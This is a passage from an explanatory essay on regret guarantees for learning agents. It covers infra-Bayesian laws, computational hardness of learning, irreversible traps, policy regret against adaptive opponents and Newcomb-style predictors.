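| A 1 at every free position | 0.667 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| The square-free sequence | 0.608 | 1.82 | 1 | 2.82 |

If Murphy has to obey the law, an agent that always takes the better action loses at most 2 points per turn. The flawed policy loses 2.82 points per turn on the square-free sequence, which the law permits. Its regret is therefore at least 0.82 points per turn no matter how patient the agent is, so a policy that learns the law can't have this flaw.

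The argument works because the two shares of 1s are close. When Murphy produces the square-free sequence, it gives up 1s at about 6% of positions, which saves the agent 0.18 points per turn. In exchange, it triggers the flaw, which loses the agent a full point. If the worse action lost the agent less than 0.18 points, this law wouldn't be enough. A law that also fixes the multiples of 25 would reduce the difference in shares to about 3%.

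If the agent's only hypothesis were that anything can happen, the flaw would not count as regret. Murphy could impose a loss of 3 points per turn by producing nothing but 1s, so it would have no reason to produce the square-free sequence. For the same reason, an agent whose laws are all infra-bandits can still fail when the observations alternate between 0 and 1. With these losses, the agent loses only 2.5 points per turn from alternation and the flaw together.

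The main hope for infra-Bayesianism in the essay is based on this example. A fairly small class of laws might approximate every environment the agent is likely to meet well enough to rule out all serious flaws. But nobody has said precisely which environments these are or which laws would be enough.

### When things go better than the laws predict

The essay's main objection is that an agent with low regret can still take an obviously bad action when it gets luckier than its laws explain. Suppose an agent has learned that touching a hot stove loses it 1 point, and that it may earn anywhere from 0 to 10 points during the rest of the day. This law guarantees the agent at least 0 points a day if it never touches the stove.

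Now suppose the agent's policy is to touch the stove after any day that brings more than 1 point. Murphy would have to give the agent more than 1 point to make it lose 1, so Murphy never does this, and the policy has no regret relative to the law. In a real environment that gives 5 points a day, the agent burns its hand every day and earns 4 points a day, which is far more than the law guarantees but less than it could have earned by leaving the stove alone.

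Choosing the infra-Bayes-optimal policy, which maximizes worst-case value averaged over a prior on laws, may not help either. The essay's agent that believes false promises in Morse code can go wrong again if its prior strongly favours laws that force Murphy to keep such promises. It reasons that if Murphy were not forced to keep them, he would use the observations to do harm instead of sending messages.

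One proposed remedy is to add laws of the form "the stove burns, and everything else costs at most x on average", for many values of x. Murphy would then have little room to trigger a flaw by being kinder than the laws explain. The essay argues that "on average" is hard to turn into a law. For example, a law might require a certain number of good observations in every 100 turns, but an environment whose good and bad runs keep getting longer eventually violates every law with a fixed window.

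The alternative is to average over the agent's whole discounted future, but then the law has to be stated in terms of γ. To illustrate the problem, the essay uses a law under which a stove burns the agent at most 1/(1 − γ) times and then turns things to gold. With γ = 0.999, testing this law takes 1,000 burns, and the first 1,000 turns carry about 63% of the total discounted weight. A more patient agent has to accept more burns, so the test never becomes a negligible part of its discounted future.

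The objection is correct about what a regret bound guarantees, but it doesn't show that every infra-Bayesian agent would behave this way. The agent in the proof for infra-bandits follows average rewards, so in most environments it would soon learn to avoid the stove. The theory still needs a theorem that excludes the bad policies without requiring a law for every source of good luck.

### Is the agent too pessimistic?

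Kosoy describes the adversary in worst-case planning as mainly a metaphor for features of the real world that are hard to model. A common complaint is that the world isn't hostile, but Appel and Kosoy say that an agent with low regret also benefits when the environment isn't hostile. Several laws may be true at once, and the agent's average reward must approach or exceed the highest value that any of them guarantees.

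This reply answers the objection that the agent can only ever expect the worst, but not the one about the stove, which concerns good luck that none of the agent's laws captures.

The agent's pessimism also depends on how the designer divides possibilities between laws. Suppose a student can study or hold a party. Studying is worth 0.8 in ordinary life and 0 if a disaster is coming, while the party is worth 0.2 either way. If ordinary life and disaster are separate laws with prior weights of 0.9 and 0.1, studying has an average value of 0.72, so the student studies. If a single law permits both, studying has a worst-case value of 0, so the student holds a party. The agent can weigh separate laws against each other and learn which are false, but it always plans for the worst possibility within each law.

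### A first implementation

Aryal and colleagues built a proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian agent for small problems. It stores only the corner points of each set of possibilities, because the worst case always occurs at a corner and updates never create new corners. When they gave the agent a single distribution in four ordinary two-armed bandits, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent, as expected.

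Aryal and colleagues next tested the agent on two arms with the same intervals as A and B in the first table, but the average rewards could change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose B, which guarantees 0.4. Each Bayesian agent put all its prior weight on one corner of the permitted region, and some of these agents prefer A, which may yield only 0.3. The comparison is weak because, as they acknowledge, a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the region would also prefer B.

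The agent learns nothing in this test. It would stay with B even if A kept giving higher rewards, because its one law lets Murphy lower A's reward at any time. An agent with several narrower laws about A could learn to do better.

A third test involves Newcomb's problem, in which the environment predicts the agent's choice. The last test, the trap bandit, does involve learning. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, these are the only payoffs. In a risky world, the better-looking arm also has a small chance of a catastrophe that loses the agent 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent uses an ordinary prior over which arm is which, but plans for the worst about whether the world is risky.

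The Bayesian agents start with a definite probability that the world is risky. Some always take the arm with the highest expected reward ("greedy"), and others use Thompson sampling.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior probability of risk | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
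| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 99% | 28.8 | 124.8 | 7.5% |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 595.2 | 950.4 | 64.5% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1.5% |

Regret here is ordinary regret, measured against an agent that knows the true world. When nearly all worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a greedy Bayesian agent with the right prior, and far better than one that badly underestimates the risk. When nearly all worlds are safe, its median regret is about a hundred times that of the greedy Bayesian agent. In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm earns 0.4 points less on average than a pull of the better arm, so a regret of 39.6 equals 99 such pulls. The agent avoids the better arm almost completely because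 it can't rule out a trap.

These results measure how much an agent loses from a wrong prior more than how much it loses from a missing hypothesis. The Bayesian agents' hypotheses include both kinds of world, so their priors contain a grain of truth in every run. The infra-Bayesian agent's set of possibilities also includes the true world. A harder test would use an environment that no agent can fully describe but that has one regularity the infra-Bayesian agent can represent.

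The implementation handles only stateless problems, in which an action doesn't affect later choices, with finitely many outcomes and small sets of hypotheses. Aryal and colleagues say that the regret still grows linearly with time, unlike the √N regret in Kosoy's theorem. They have not yet tested planning over many steps.

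## What limits does computation place on these guarantees?

Most of the regret bounds for infra-Bayesian agents ignore computing time. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that even with unlimited time, no computable learner can benefit from every property a computer could work out.

### The sequence that does the opposite

Putnam was arguing against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which he took to be an attempt to specify a "universal learning machine", as Sterkenburg explains in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2018). *Solomonoff induction* gives a short version of the argument against such a machine. For any computable predictor, a program can run the predictor on the sequence so far and output whichever bit the predictor gives the lower probability, or either bit if there is a tie. Repeating this at each step produces a computable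 sequence. The predictor gives each bit of that sequence a probability of at most 1/2, so it incurs at least one bit of log loss per symbol forever, while the program that generates the sequence incurs none.

Against Laplace's rule, for example, the procedure can produce 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. The rule initially gives a 1 a probability of 1/2, so we may write a 0. That probability then falls to 1/3, so we write a 1, which brings it back to 1/2. This sequence defeats the rule, though a machine with two states could predict it. A designer can add this pattern to the predictor's hypotheses, but the improved predictor is still computable, so another sequence defeats it.

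Suppose an agent earns 1 for each bit it guesses correctly. The property "this program generates the bits" has a V(P) of 1, because a policy that contains the program can run it to predict each bit. A deterministic agent earns nothing on the sequence that always opposes its guesses, and randomising raises its average only to about 1/2. So if C contains every computable property, no computable policy satisfies the property guarantee.

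Solomonoff's predictor covers every computable sequence, but its forecasts are only limit-computable, so anyone using them must stop the approximation at some point. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the resulting predictor is computable, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

### How much more the learner needs

A designer could settle for an agent that learns only the simple computable sequences. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) shows that a predictor that learns every sequence with a program of up to n bits must itself be at least about n bits long. A sequence counts as learned if the predictor makes only finitely many mistakes on it. For any computable predictor, there is a sequence that contradicts every prediction it makes. A program for that sequence needs only the predictor's own program and a few extra instructions, so a simple predictor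 always fails on some simple sequence.

Simple predictors can still learn some complex sequences. For example, one that always predicts 0 learns any sequence that begins with a million random bits and continues with zeros forever. But it can't learn all sequences of even moderate complexity.

Legg also describes a predictor only slightly longer than n bits that learns all the sequences with programs of up to n bits. It contains h, the number of those programs that generate infinite sequences. At each step it runs all the programs until h of them have produced enough symbols, then predicts with one that fits the data. But no program can calculate h for every n.

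For large n, nobody could prove that a particular predictor has this ability. If a proof existed, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one, then print the predictor. That program would describe the predictor in far fewer than n bits, which is impossible. Legg estimates that the limit is around n = 1,000 for reasonable formal systems.

These problems come from sequences that take extremely long to compute. One short predictor can learn every sequence whose nth symbol takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute. After n symbols, it runs all programs of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each and predicts with the first one that matches the symbols so far. The predictor can be simple because it is much slower than the programs it learns to predict. After 50 symbols, it may need about 5 × 10^30 steps to predict the next one.

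The auction of Oesterheld and colleagues shows that an agent can be only slightly slower than its hypotheses if it adds them gradually. But the agent then takes longer to reach some hypotheses. If it runs only the first t programs on its list in round t, and the list contains all bit strings in order of length, it doesn't reach a 40-bit program until more than a trillion rounds have passed.

### Checking, finding and acting

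Limiting C to properties that take little time to compute isn't enough either, as the example of factoring products of large primes showed. Multiplying large primes is thought to be a one-way function, meaning it is easy to compute, but finding an input that gives a particular output is infeasible. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, though much of cryptography relies on them.

Suppose f is a one-way function, and in each round an environment picks a random 128-bit number x, displays f(x), and gives a reward of 1 if the agent enters x. If the program for f is short and the environment reveals x after each round, the agent may soon learn the rule for rewards. It can then check any answer by computing f once. But to earn the reward it has to find x, which would take about 5 × 10^21 years on average at a billion guesses per second. When the reward depends on entering a long fixed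 password, the hard part is finding the rule, because an agent that knows the password can type it.

| Rule in the environment | Checking a proposed rule | Finding the rule | Acting on the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every even-numbered bit is 1 | easy | easy | easy |
| A fixed 128-bit password earns a reward | easy | infeasible | easy |
| Entering the x behind the displayed f(x) earns a reward | easy | easy, if the environment reveals x | infeasible |

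V(P) should therefore be the most that a policy within the agent's time limit can secure. With a one-way function, no such policy secures more than a negligible amount, so the guarantee requires almost nothing of the agent. Oesterheld and colleagues build this limit into their theory by admitting only efficient programs as hypotheses, so the class contains hypotheses the agent could use, whether or not anyone has a simple description of the environment.

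This doesn't exclude passwords, which are hard to find because a wrong guess reveals so little. But Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed that some rules are hard to find even with plenty of informative examples. Their method uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. Tiegel (2022) summarises the method in *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems*.

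A learner can therefore make its own examples by encrypting zeros and ones and labeling each encrypted message with the original bit. With a 256-bit key, about 18,000 examples contain enough information to pick out a rule that is right at least 99% of the time, with 99% confidence. The true rule, decryption with the secret key, is quick to apply, but a learner that found an accurate rule efficiently would have broken the encryption.

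Kearns and Valiant used this argument to show that logical formulas and finite automata (machines with a finite number of states) are hard to learn if, for example, the RSA encryption system is secure. In these examples, the true rule is in the hypothesis class, so realizability doesn't ensure that learning is feasible.

### When no rule fits perfectly

Some classes are easy to learn under realizability but hard to learn without it. The best-known example is the class of halfspaces, which are rules that compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold. A lender uses a halfspace if it adds up an applicant's points for income, savings and debts, then approves everyone whose total is above a certain score.

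If some halfspace labels every example correctly, efficient algorithms can find one that is nearly perfect. But if the best halfspace makes a few mistakes, Tiegel proves that no efficient algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing in the worst case, even if the rule it learns doesn't have to be a halfspace. This holds even when the best halfspace's error rate shrinks towards zero as the number of features grows. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, which many modern encryption systems also depend on.

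The proof uses a cloud of points that follow a bell curve in almost every direction. Along one hidden direction, they instead lie in thin, evenly spaced layers whose labels alternate between +1 and −1. A polynomial that changes sign between layers labels nearly all the points correctly, failing only in the outermost layers because it can change sign only a limited number of times. If we treat each product of coordinates as a separate feature, this polynomial becomes a halfspace. An efficient learner that did better than guessing could distinguish the layered cloud from one with random labels, and so solve the lattice problems.

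Such a rule is a natural property for an agent to use. Suppose the agent sees a point in each round and earns 1 for labelling it correctly. The property "the halfspace with weights w is right 99% of the time" has a V(P) of 0.99, and the agent can act on it by calculating one weighted sum. A guarantee covering every w would require the agent to approach 0.99 whenever some halfspace does that well. By Tiegel's theorem, no efficient agent can always get noticeably above 0.5 in a reasonable number of rounds. A guarantee with no time limit is still possible, because the agent can keep testing more halfspaces.

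This explains why the method Hopkins and colleagues use to turn a realizable learner into an agnostic one takes so much computation. They say that no general method can avoid this unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most computer scientists think P = NP is false.

Assumptions about the data help somewhat. If the features follow independent bell curves, efficient algorithms can find a halfspace whose error is at most a constant multiple of the best possible. Getting within ε of the best error is much harder. The standard method takes about d^(1/ε²) steps for d features, ignoring constants in the exponent, which is 10^200 steps for 100 features and ε = 0.1. Tiegel shows that no method can do very much better.

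In *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, Huang and Juba (2026) extend this kind of result to halfspaces with a threshold of zero. They also study the problem of finding a group of people, defined by a halfspace, that a decision rule treats unfairly. A sample of 10,000 people is enough to measure the unfairness toward a given group to within about 0.01. But they show that, under a similar cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can always find a group for which the unfairness is even a small fraction of the maximum. Learning a multicalibrated predictor involves a similar search.

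### Rules that work together

An agent can also struggle to combine rules that are easy to learn separately. Suppose an applicant gets a job only by passing two tests, each of which is a halfspace, and the agent sees only who gets the job. Tiegel (2024), in *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces*, notes that nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for this problem, even when the two tests explain every result.

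If the learner saw the result of each test, it could learn the two halfspaces separately. But it doesn't know which test a rejected applicant failed. With just 20 rejected applicants, there are about a million ways to assign one failed test to each. This difficulty doesn't arise in the auction when one hypothesis covers even rounds and the other covers odd rounds, because the agent always knows which one applies.

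The evidence that learning is hard is stronger when more tests are combined. *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (2021) shows that if the number of tests grows with the number of features, however slowly, no efficient algorithm can learn the combination, under an assumption from cryptography. A designer therefore can't assume that an agent that can learn each of several properties will also learn to use them together.

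### The choice of language

Guarantees that depend on the length of a rule also depend on the language we write it in. We can translate programs between any two general-purpose programming languages, so description lengths differ by at most the length of the translator, which may be long. *Solomonoff induction* points out that for any particular sequence, the right pair of languages can make the difference as large as we like. For any given computable predictor, we can even choose a language and time limit that make it count as an approximation to Solomonoff induction.

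How much the choice of language matters depends on the guarantee. Suppose a rule takes 10 bits in one language and 40 in another. Under the log₂(1/w) bound, the predictor may incur 30 more bits of total log loss with the second language. A search through all programs in order of length would reach the rule about a billion times later in the second language than in the first. An agent with limited time therefore needs a language in which the useful properties of its environment have short descriptions, and no theorem can ensure that it has one.

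In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy looks for a language she calls "frugal". It should produce a prior that favours short descriptions and includes hypotheses sophisticated enough for the real world. The time needed to find a nearly optimal policy should grow only polynomially with the lengths of the hypothesis and the history. In environments without traps, an efficient learner with a good regret bound should also exist.

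An ordinary programming language doesn't meet these conditions, because a short program can run for an extremely long time. Kosoy says that just adding a time limit doesn't work well. Listing every state of the environment is also impractical, because twenty objects with ten states each have 10^20 combined states, and the time needed for ordinary planning grows with that number. The language has to describe the world in parts and let the agent plan without listing every combination.

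One of Kosoy's candidate languages builds large decision processes from small ones, either by combining parts that don't interact or by arranging processes on different time scales. The time needed to find the best policy then grows only polynomially with the length of the description. She lists regret bounds for this language as future work. Another candidate, string machines, builds automata from diagrams. In its full form it can express any computer program, so a designer would have to restrict it. Kosoy also thinks it plausible that deep learning algorithms already learn with something like a frugal prior.

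Kearns and Valiant's result limits how rich a frugal language can be. A hypothesis that includes a secret decryption key can be short and easy to act on. If the language had short descriptions of all such hypotheses, an efficient learner with a good regret bound could break the encryption. A frugal language must therefore leave out some rules that are simple and useful to anyone who knows them. An agent using such a language would have to treat the contents of encrypted messages as unpredictable, which an incomplete model allows.

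### Learning about computations

An agent can sometimes make a rule usable by studying it. Kosoy suggests giving the agent a computer. The resulting agents, which she calls "metacognitive", learn about programs by running them, much as they learn about their environment by acting in it.

Suppose the agent's reward depends on a function that a 30-bit program computes in a minute and a 1,000-bit program computes in a fraction of a second. The agent has only a second to answer, so if it learns only the short program, it will always answer too late. By the usual estimate for classification, about 2,500 examples are enough to find a 30-bit program that is right 99% of the time, with 99% confidence. For a 1,000-bit program, the number is about 70,000.

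A metacognitive agent can learn from 2,500 examples that a short but slow program determines its rewards. In its spare time, it can compare this program with a fast one and learn that the two always seem to agree. Running the slow program on 70,000 test inputs takes about seven weeks but requires no further examples from the environment. The agent can then use the fast program to earn its rewards.

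Kosoy hopes to turn this into a general guarantee. The amount of experience an agent needs in the outside world would depend on the complexity of the physical hypothesis, and the number of programs it has to run would depend on the complexity of the mathematical hypothesis. This would capture part of Demski's idea that agents can learn by reasoning before they face a situation.

The example leaves out how the agent finds the fast program among about 2^1000 candidates. Running more programs provides more data, but the encryption example shows that data may not be enough. Letting the agent choose which inputs to test can help. Finite automata are hard to learn from examples that someone else supplies. But if a learner can run the automaton on any input, and gets a counterexample whenever its hypothesis is wrong, known algorithms can learn the automaton with a number of queries polynomial in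 the number of states.

An agent that can run programs has the first ability, and can often get the second by predicting outputs and noticing its mistakes. Kosoy therefore suggests automata as a starting point for research on these agents. The existing results aren't strong enough for her purposes. She wants the number of queries to depend on the length of the automaton's description rather than its number of states, which can be enormous even when the description is short.

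Metacognitive agents could also consider hypotheses that are too slow to run. "The world behaves like program q" is simple to state, even if the agent can work out only a little of what q does. If the world is computable, some such hypothesis is true. The agent's remaining uncertainty is then about computations, and it still needs incomplete hypotheses because it can't represent every fact about them. But running most programs does no lasting harm, so the agent can explore computations much more freely than the outside world.

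## What happens when actions are irreversible or the environment reacts?

In the outside world, an agent's first mistake may be permanent, and the agent may then never benefit from a property of the environment, even if that property takes only one bit to state.

### A choice made too early

Leike gives an example with two environments. In the first, action α leads to rewards of 0 forever, and action β leads to rewards of 1 forever. The second environment swaps these effects. The agent must choose before it has any evidence about which environment it is in. If it takes α with probability p, its expected regret is p in the first environment and 1 − p in the second, so it is at least 1/2 in one of them. A more patient agent does no better, because the loss lasts forever.

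The properties "α is the good action" and "β is the good action" are both very simple and have V(P) = 1, and an agent that knows which one holds can take the good action immediately. But no single policy can achieve a value of 1 in both cases, so no policy satisfies the property guarantee for a class C that contains both properties.

A Bayesian agent can still choose the action with the best expected outcome. If it gives the first environment a probability of 0.9, it takes β and has an average regret of 0.1, though it loses everything in the second environment. With more hypotheses, finding a good policy can take too much computation. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* reports that when there are traps, approximating the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard (at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check), even for a small number of deterministic hypotheses with few states.

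A logic puzzle shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose there are 50 true-or-false variables and 200 conditions, each of the form "variable 3 is true, or variable 8 is false, or variable 20 is true". The agent considers 200 environments equally likely, one for each condition, and sets the variables one at a time. Once it satisfies its environment's condition, it gets a reward of 1 forever. If it sets all 50 variables without doing so, it gets 0 forever.

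For a patient agent, the value of a plan is the share of the 200 conditions it satisfies. Finding the plan that satisfies the most conditions is NP-hard, and so is reliably finding one that comes close. The task would be easy if the agent could start again after a failure, because random settings satisfy any given condition seven times out of eight.

### Acting well from here on

A weaker standard requires only that the agent eventually act as well as it can from its current situation. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, studied two versions of this standard for the class of all computable deterministic environments. The strong version requires the gap between the agent's value and the best value achievable given its history so far to go to zero. The weak version requires only the average gap over time to go to zero, so the agent may keep making serious mistakes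 if they become rare enough.

They proved that no deterministic agent meets the strong version if its discounting is computable. Suppose the action "up" always pays 1/2 and "down" pays nothing. An agent that meets the strong version here must eventually stop making long runs of "down". Now suppose the environment changes so that, from then on, a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 forever. The agent never makes such a run, so it never finds the reward.

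With ordinary discounting, an agent can meet the weak version by exploring in bursts that become longer and rarer, but an argument like Putnam's shows that no computable deterministic agent can meet it. With some other kinds of discounting, no deterministic agent can meet it, computable or not. For example, if step k has weight 1/(k(k+1)), half of the remaining weight at step t lies beyond step 2t. The agent may then have to explore for as many steps as it has already taken to find a reward, and such bursts never become a negligible fraction of its steps.

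An agent can meet either version even after trapping itself, as with the earlier result for Thompson sampling. To get from this kind of optimality to low regret, Leike assumes that the agent can recover from mistakes. Suppose it follows the worst possible policy for t steps and then switches to the best one. In a recoverable environment, as t grows, the value it can expect from then on approaches the value it would have had if it had followed the best policy from the start. Under this assumption, Leike proves that the average regret of his Thompson sampling agent goes to zero, provided its planning horizon grows more slowly than its age.

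The assumption is very strong if γ is fixed. Suppose it takes 100 steps without reward to get back from a mistake. With γ = 0.99, those steps always carry 63% of the remaining weight, so the environment is not recoverable. Leike suggests giving step t a weight of e^(−√t)/√t, which makes the agent more patient over time. The 100 steps then carry about 39% of the remaining weight at step 10,000, but only 5% at step one million.

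### Simple to state, slow to find

The password game showed that even without traps, an agent may need far too long to learn a simple property. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* uses this game to rule out a regret bound that grows only polynomially with the length of the environment's description and the number of steps needed to get from one state to another. Some bandit problems do have a bound of this sort, in which regret grows as the square root of the amount of information the agent has to learn.

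Lengthening a password from 20 bits to 40 adds only about 20 bits to the description and roughly doubles the number of steps between states, but it raises the average number of attempts from about 524,000 to about 550 billion.

The feedback matters more than the length of the password. If the terminal rejected each wrong bit at once, the agent would need at most 20 wrong guesses to find a 20-bit password. A designer choosing C therefore also has to consider what the agent observes when it is partly right.

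### An opponent that copies the agent

Other agents can also make an environment irreversible, because they remember what the agent did. They also cause a problem for the usual definition of regret, which compares the agent's reward with what another action would have earned against the same moves by the opponent. If the opponent reacts to the agent, another action would have led to different moves.

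Suppose an agent plays 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat. As before, mutual cooperation pays 0.6, mutual defection pays 0.2, a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. An agent that always defects earns 1 in the first round and 0.2 in each later round, for a total of 20.8. Its opponent cooperates once and then defects 99 times, and constant cooperation against those same moves would have earned only 0.6. The agent therefore has no regret in the usual sense, although it would have earned 60 if it had cooperated from the start.

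| Agent | Total reward | Regret against the opponent's actual moves | Regret if the opponent reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 20.8 | 0 | 39.2 |
| Always cooperates | 60 | 40 | 0 |

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, call the quantity in the last column policy regret. Let r_t(x_1, …, x_t) be the reward in round t after the actions x_1 to x_t, and let X_1, X_2 and so on be the agent's actual actions. The usual regret is

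max over y of E Σ [r_t(X_1, …, X_(t−1), y) − r_t(X_1, …, X_t)]

and the policy regret is

max over y of Σ r_t(y, …, y) − E Σ r_t(X_1, …, X_t)

The first formula evaluates y as if the opponent still reacted to the agent's real past actions. Arora and colleagues point out that an agent can exploit this if some action makes the opponent ruin the next round whatever the agent does. The agent can repeat that action and have almost no regret, because every alternative looks equally bad. Low policy regret doesn't imply low regret in the usual sense either, as the second row of the table shows. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) raises the question of whether it does.

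### Opponents that forget

No agent can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent. Arora and colleagues prove this with an opponent that picks the action the agent is most likely to take first. If the agent starts with that action, it earns nothing from the second round on. Otherwise it earns 1 in every later round. With two actions, the agent takes the wrong one first with probability at least 1/2, so its policy regret over T rounds is at least (T − 1)/2. As in Leike's trap, one wrong action causes a permanent loss, here because the opponent remembers it. A less contrived example is an opponent that cooperates until the agent first defects and then defects forever, so the agent can't try defecting even once without losing its cooperation.

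Low policy regret is possible if the opponent reacts only to the current action and the last m actions. Arora and colleagues run an ordinary bandit algorithm but repeat each action it chooses for a batch of rounds. They then give the algorithm the batch's average reward as if it came from a single round. Only the rewards in the first m rounds of each batch depend on what the agent did before that batch.

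For tit-for-tat, m is 1. With batches of 47 rounds, a batch of cooperation that follows a batch of defection earns 0 in the first round and 0.6 in each later round, an average of 0.59. A batch of defection that follows a batch of cooperation earns 1 in the first round and 0.2 in each later round, an average of 0.22. The bandit algorithm therefore learns to cooperate. It would learn to defect if it compared actions against the opponent's actual moves.

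For k actions, the policy regret after T rounds is at most about

(m + 1) · (7k log k)^(1/3) · T^(2/3)

With two actions and m = 1, the bound is about 0.04 per round after a million rounds, using batches of 47. The agent doesn't need to know m, but the bound grows in proportion to m + 1. Ofer Dekel and colleagues later proved that T^(2/3) is the best possible rate for bandits of this kind.

### Opponents in a changing world

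Learning is harder if the game also has states that change with each move. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, consider a player who plays K episodes of H steps each and sees the states and rewards but not the opponent's moves. They prove that regret against the best fixed policy for the opponent's actual play can be at least on the order of

min(√(2^H · K), K)

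With H = 20, the average regret may not start to fall until after about a million episodes. The proof uses a kind of password game in which the opponent scrambles the states at random in every episode, so the player can't tell from them whether its moves so far were right.

Tian and colleagues therefore use a lower standard, the minimax value of the game, which is the most the player can secure against the worst opponent. They give an efficient algorithm whose regret against this value grows roughly as K^(2/3), regardless of how many moves the opponent has. This is a property guarantee in which P contains only the rules of the game. The guarantee is weak when the opponent is cooperative. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an agent that knows only the rules can secure just 0.2, while one that knows it is playing tit-for-tat can secure about 0.6.

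*Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) shows that meeting the higher standard, competing with the best fixed policy, generally takes too much data even if the learner sees the opponent's moves and the opponent only switches between a limited number of policies. Regret can grow as slowly as √K if the opponent reveals its whole policy and the sets of policies involved are not too large.

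Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, find that a limit on the opponent's memory is no longer enough to keep policy regret low in these games, because the opponent may change how it reacts from one episode to the next. Even if it always reacts the same way, its reaction to one policy may reveal nothing about its reaction to another. The player then has to try the policies almost one by one, and with 5 states, 5 steps and 2 actions, there are about 34 million deterministic policies.

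Nguyen-Tang and Arora get policy regret of order √T over T episodes by also assuming that the opponent reacts similarly to similar policies. In a small game where the opponent has two actions and reacts only to the player's current policy, their bound on average regret per episode falls to 10% of the maximum reward after about 500,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

### A predictor with two boxes

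An opponent that reacts to the agent's current policy is in effect a predictor. The best-known example is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor that is always right offers an agent two boxes. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1 million if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expects the agent to take both.

Suppose the agent knows all this. To calculate V(P), we could treat the contents of the boxes as fixed, which gives two possible environments, one with a full box and one with an empty box. Taking both boxes brings $1,000 more in each, and the most any policy can guarantee is $1,000. But if we let the contents depend on the policy, taking one box guarantees $1 million. The formal definition of an environment doesn't settle which calculation is right, because it lets an environment depend only on actions and observations, not on the policy itself.

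The two calculations differ in the same way as the two kinds of regret against tit-for-tat. An agent that takes one box seems to lose $1,000 each time if the contents are treated as fixed, while an agent that takes both loses $999,000 if the contents depend on its policy. Philosophers disagree about which comparison matters for a single choice, but the second is more useful for a guarantee about long-run reward because it compares what agents with different policies would actually receive.

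If the agent faces the problem many times, even an ordinary bandit algorithm learns to take one box, because one box pays $1 million on average and two boxes pay $1,000. The algorithm doesn't need to model why the payoffs differ. A theory of planning still has to represent the predictor somehow, especially if, before acting, the agent observes something that depends on the prediction.

According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, infra-Bayesian laws can represent such environments, even though a law refers only to actions and observations. One way is to let Murphy choose the prediction and to specify that the agent receives the highest possible reward forever if its action contradicts that prediction. Murphy therefore avoids predictions that the agent would contradict.

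| Agent's policy | Murphy predicts one box | Murphy predicts both boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1 million | highest reward forever | $1 million |
| Take both boxes | highest reward forever | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent therefore plans to take one box, and V(P) is $1 million. The extra reward exists only in the agent's hypothesis, and the agent never receives it when the predictor is accurate.

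This method fails if the agent never gets a chance to contradict a false prediction. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the large one only if it expects the agent to take just that box on seeing it full. An agent that would do this always finds $1 million. But under the law, Murphy can predict the opposite and show an empty box. The agent never sees a full box, so none of its actions contradicts the prediction, and the law guarantees only $1,000. If the predictor sometimes filled the box by mistake, the agent could occasionally prove Murphy wrong, and the law could guarantee nearly $1 million.

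### What the remedies assume

The simplest way to deal with traps is to divide time into episodes and reset the environment after each one. Leike's two environments then become an ordinary bandit problem, since the agent can try α in one episode and β in the next. But the reset has to cover everything that affects later rewards. This is realistic for a simulator, but not for a world with people or other learning agents who remember earlier episodes. Nguyen-Tang and Arora prove that an opponent with unlimited memory can force policy regret proportional to the number of episodes, even though the game resets after each one.

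Assuming that mistakes are recoverable is less strict, since the agent only needs some way to return to where it was before the mistake. Arora and colleagues point out that limiting the opponent's memory serves the same purpose. However, the agent can't safely test whether its environment is recoverable, because an environment with a trap may look exactly like one without it until the agent is caught.

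Kosoy suggests that her metacognitive agents could make it computationally easier to plan around traps by running programs before taking a dangerous action. This might help with the logic puzzle, where the agent knows all the conditions but can't easily work out the best plan, but not with Leike's example, where the agent can't determine which environment is real through any amount of computation.

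Another approach in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, the Expanding Safety Envelope, starts with a policy or a set of actions that the designer knows to be safe. By exploring only these, the agent may discover that other actions are safe, and exploring those may reveal more. The guarantee compares the agent with the best policy that uses only actions the agent can discover to be safe in this way, so the agent doesn't have to try a dangerous action just because it might lead to a reward.

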